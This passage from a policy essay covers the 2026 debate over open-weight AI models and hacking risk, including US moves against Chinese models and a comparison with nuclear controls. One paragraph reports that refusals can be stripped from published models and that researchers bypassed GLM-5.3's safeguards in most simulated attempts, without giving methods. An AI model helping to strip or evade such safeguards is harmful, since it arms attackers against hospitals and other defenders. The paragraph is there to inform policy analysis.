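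That autumn, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month with little public sign of unusual harm. A wave of serious flaw disclosures, which people called "Black October", followed a few weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders who search harder also find more flaws, and a count of flaws doesn't show which models attackers used.

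Supporters of open models also argue that openness helps defence. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Hospitals and factories are slow to install fixes, which supports Papadatos's argument in their case. Mozilla's record supports Delangue's argument for large software developers.

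For hacking, the evidence favours making adaptation the main aim. Controls that add a few months are mainly useful if defenders use those months to install fixes. But even a short delay can be valuable when the harm is irreversible, so Uren's description of the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle" is too strong as a general rule.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

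American policy in the summer of 2026 dealt mainly with closed models. On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government a new frontier model up to 30 days before release. The Next Web reported that the scheme did not cover open models. Congress considered bills that would let officials restrict or shut down a dangerous model, but no developer can shut down copies of published weights on other people's machines.

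By mid-July the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Lawfare cites an Axios report in which someone close to the administration claimed that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

A ban would have affected many businesses. Axios reported that around the time Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) argues that American start-ups depend on such models because Anthropic and OpenAI charge so much. It warns that restrictions would push the rest of the world towards Chinese technology, and calls for more support for American open models instead.

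Most of the large technology companies backed an open letter against banning open-weight models. Anthropic responded that it had never called for a ban. It wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and action against chip smuggling and large-scale distillation. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, calls this a ban in all but name.

Whether Iaso is right depends on how testers treat safeguards. People can remove a published model's refusals, so a tester who judged each model without its safeguards would fail almost any open-weight model with strong hacking skills. A tester who judged models as released might pass some of them, but the result would be a poor guide to what people could do with the model a week later. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts.

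The dispute continued into October. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells closed ones. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change gives a reason for openness that doesn't depend on security, which is to stop a few companies from concentrating power.

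A ban on Chinese models would have limited effects on attackers. The US government could order American cloud companies to stop running the models, which would make heavy use less convenient, but it could not recall the weights or stop a criminal abroad from using them. American defenders would also lose tools like the one Hugging Face relied on in July.

### What nuclear controls had that AI controls lack

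The nuclear regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take as a model depends on a scarce material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which countries make in specialised plants, and inspectors can measure how much of it a plant holds. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, from a site it inspects within about a month. Detection that fast would give other governments some warning before the material became a weapon.

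Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but companies sell them in huge numbers for ordinary purposes, and no international agency counts them. The number needed to train a model can also be small compared with the number smuggled. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, while the central estimate for smuggling into China in 2024 was 140,000. If that estimate is right, less than 2 per cent of that year's smuggled chips would have been enough for a run of that size.

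Countries that built nuclear bombs didn't give everyone else a working copy, so each later country had to do most of the work itself. When an AI developer behind the frontier publishes its model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can catch up with that developer the same day.

Non-proliferation also relied on most countries agreeing not to build bombs, including many that probably could have. AI has no such agreement, but one would need far fewer participants. Only a few companies publish the weights of models close to the frontier, and most of those companies are Chinese. The Chinese government, which already decides whether some of their researchers may travel abroad, could probably order them to keep new weights private. Future open-weight models would then have to come from developers like Amazon, which are further behind the frontier.
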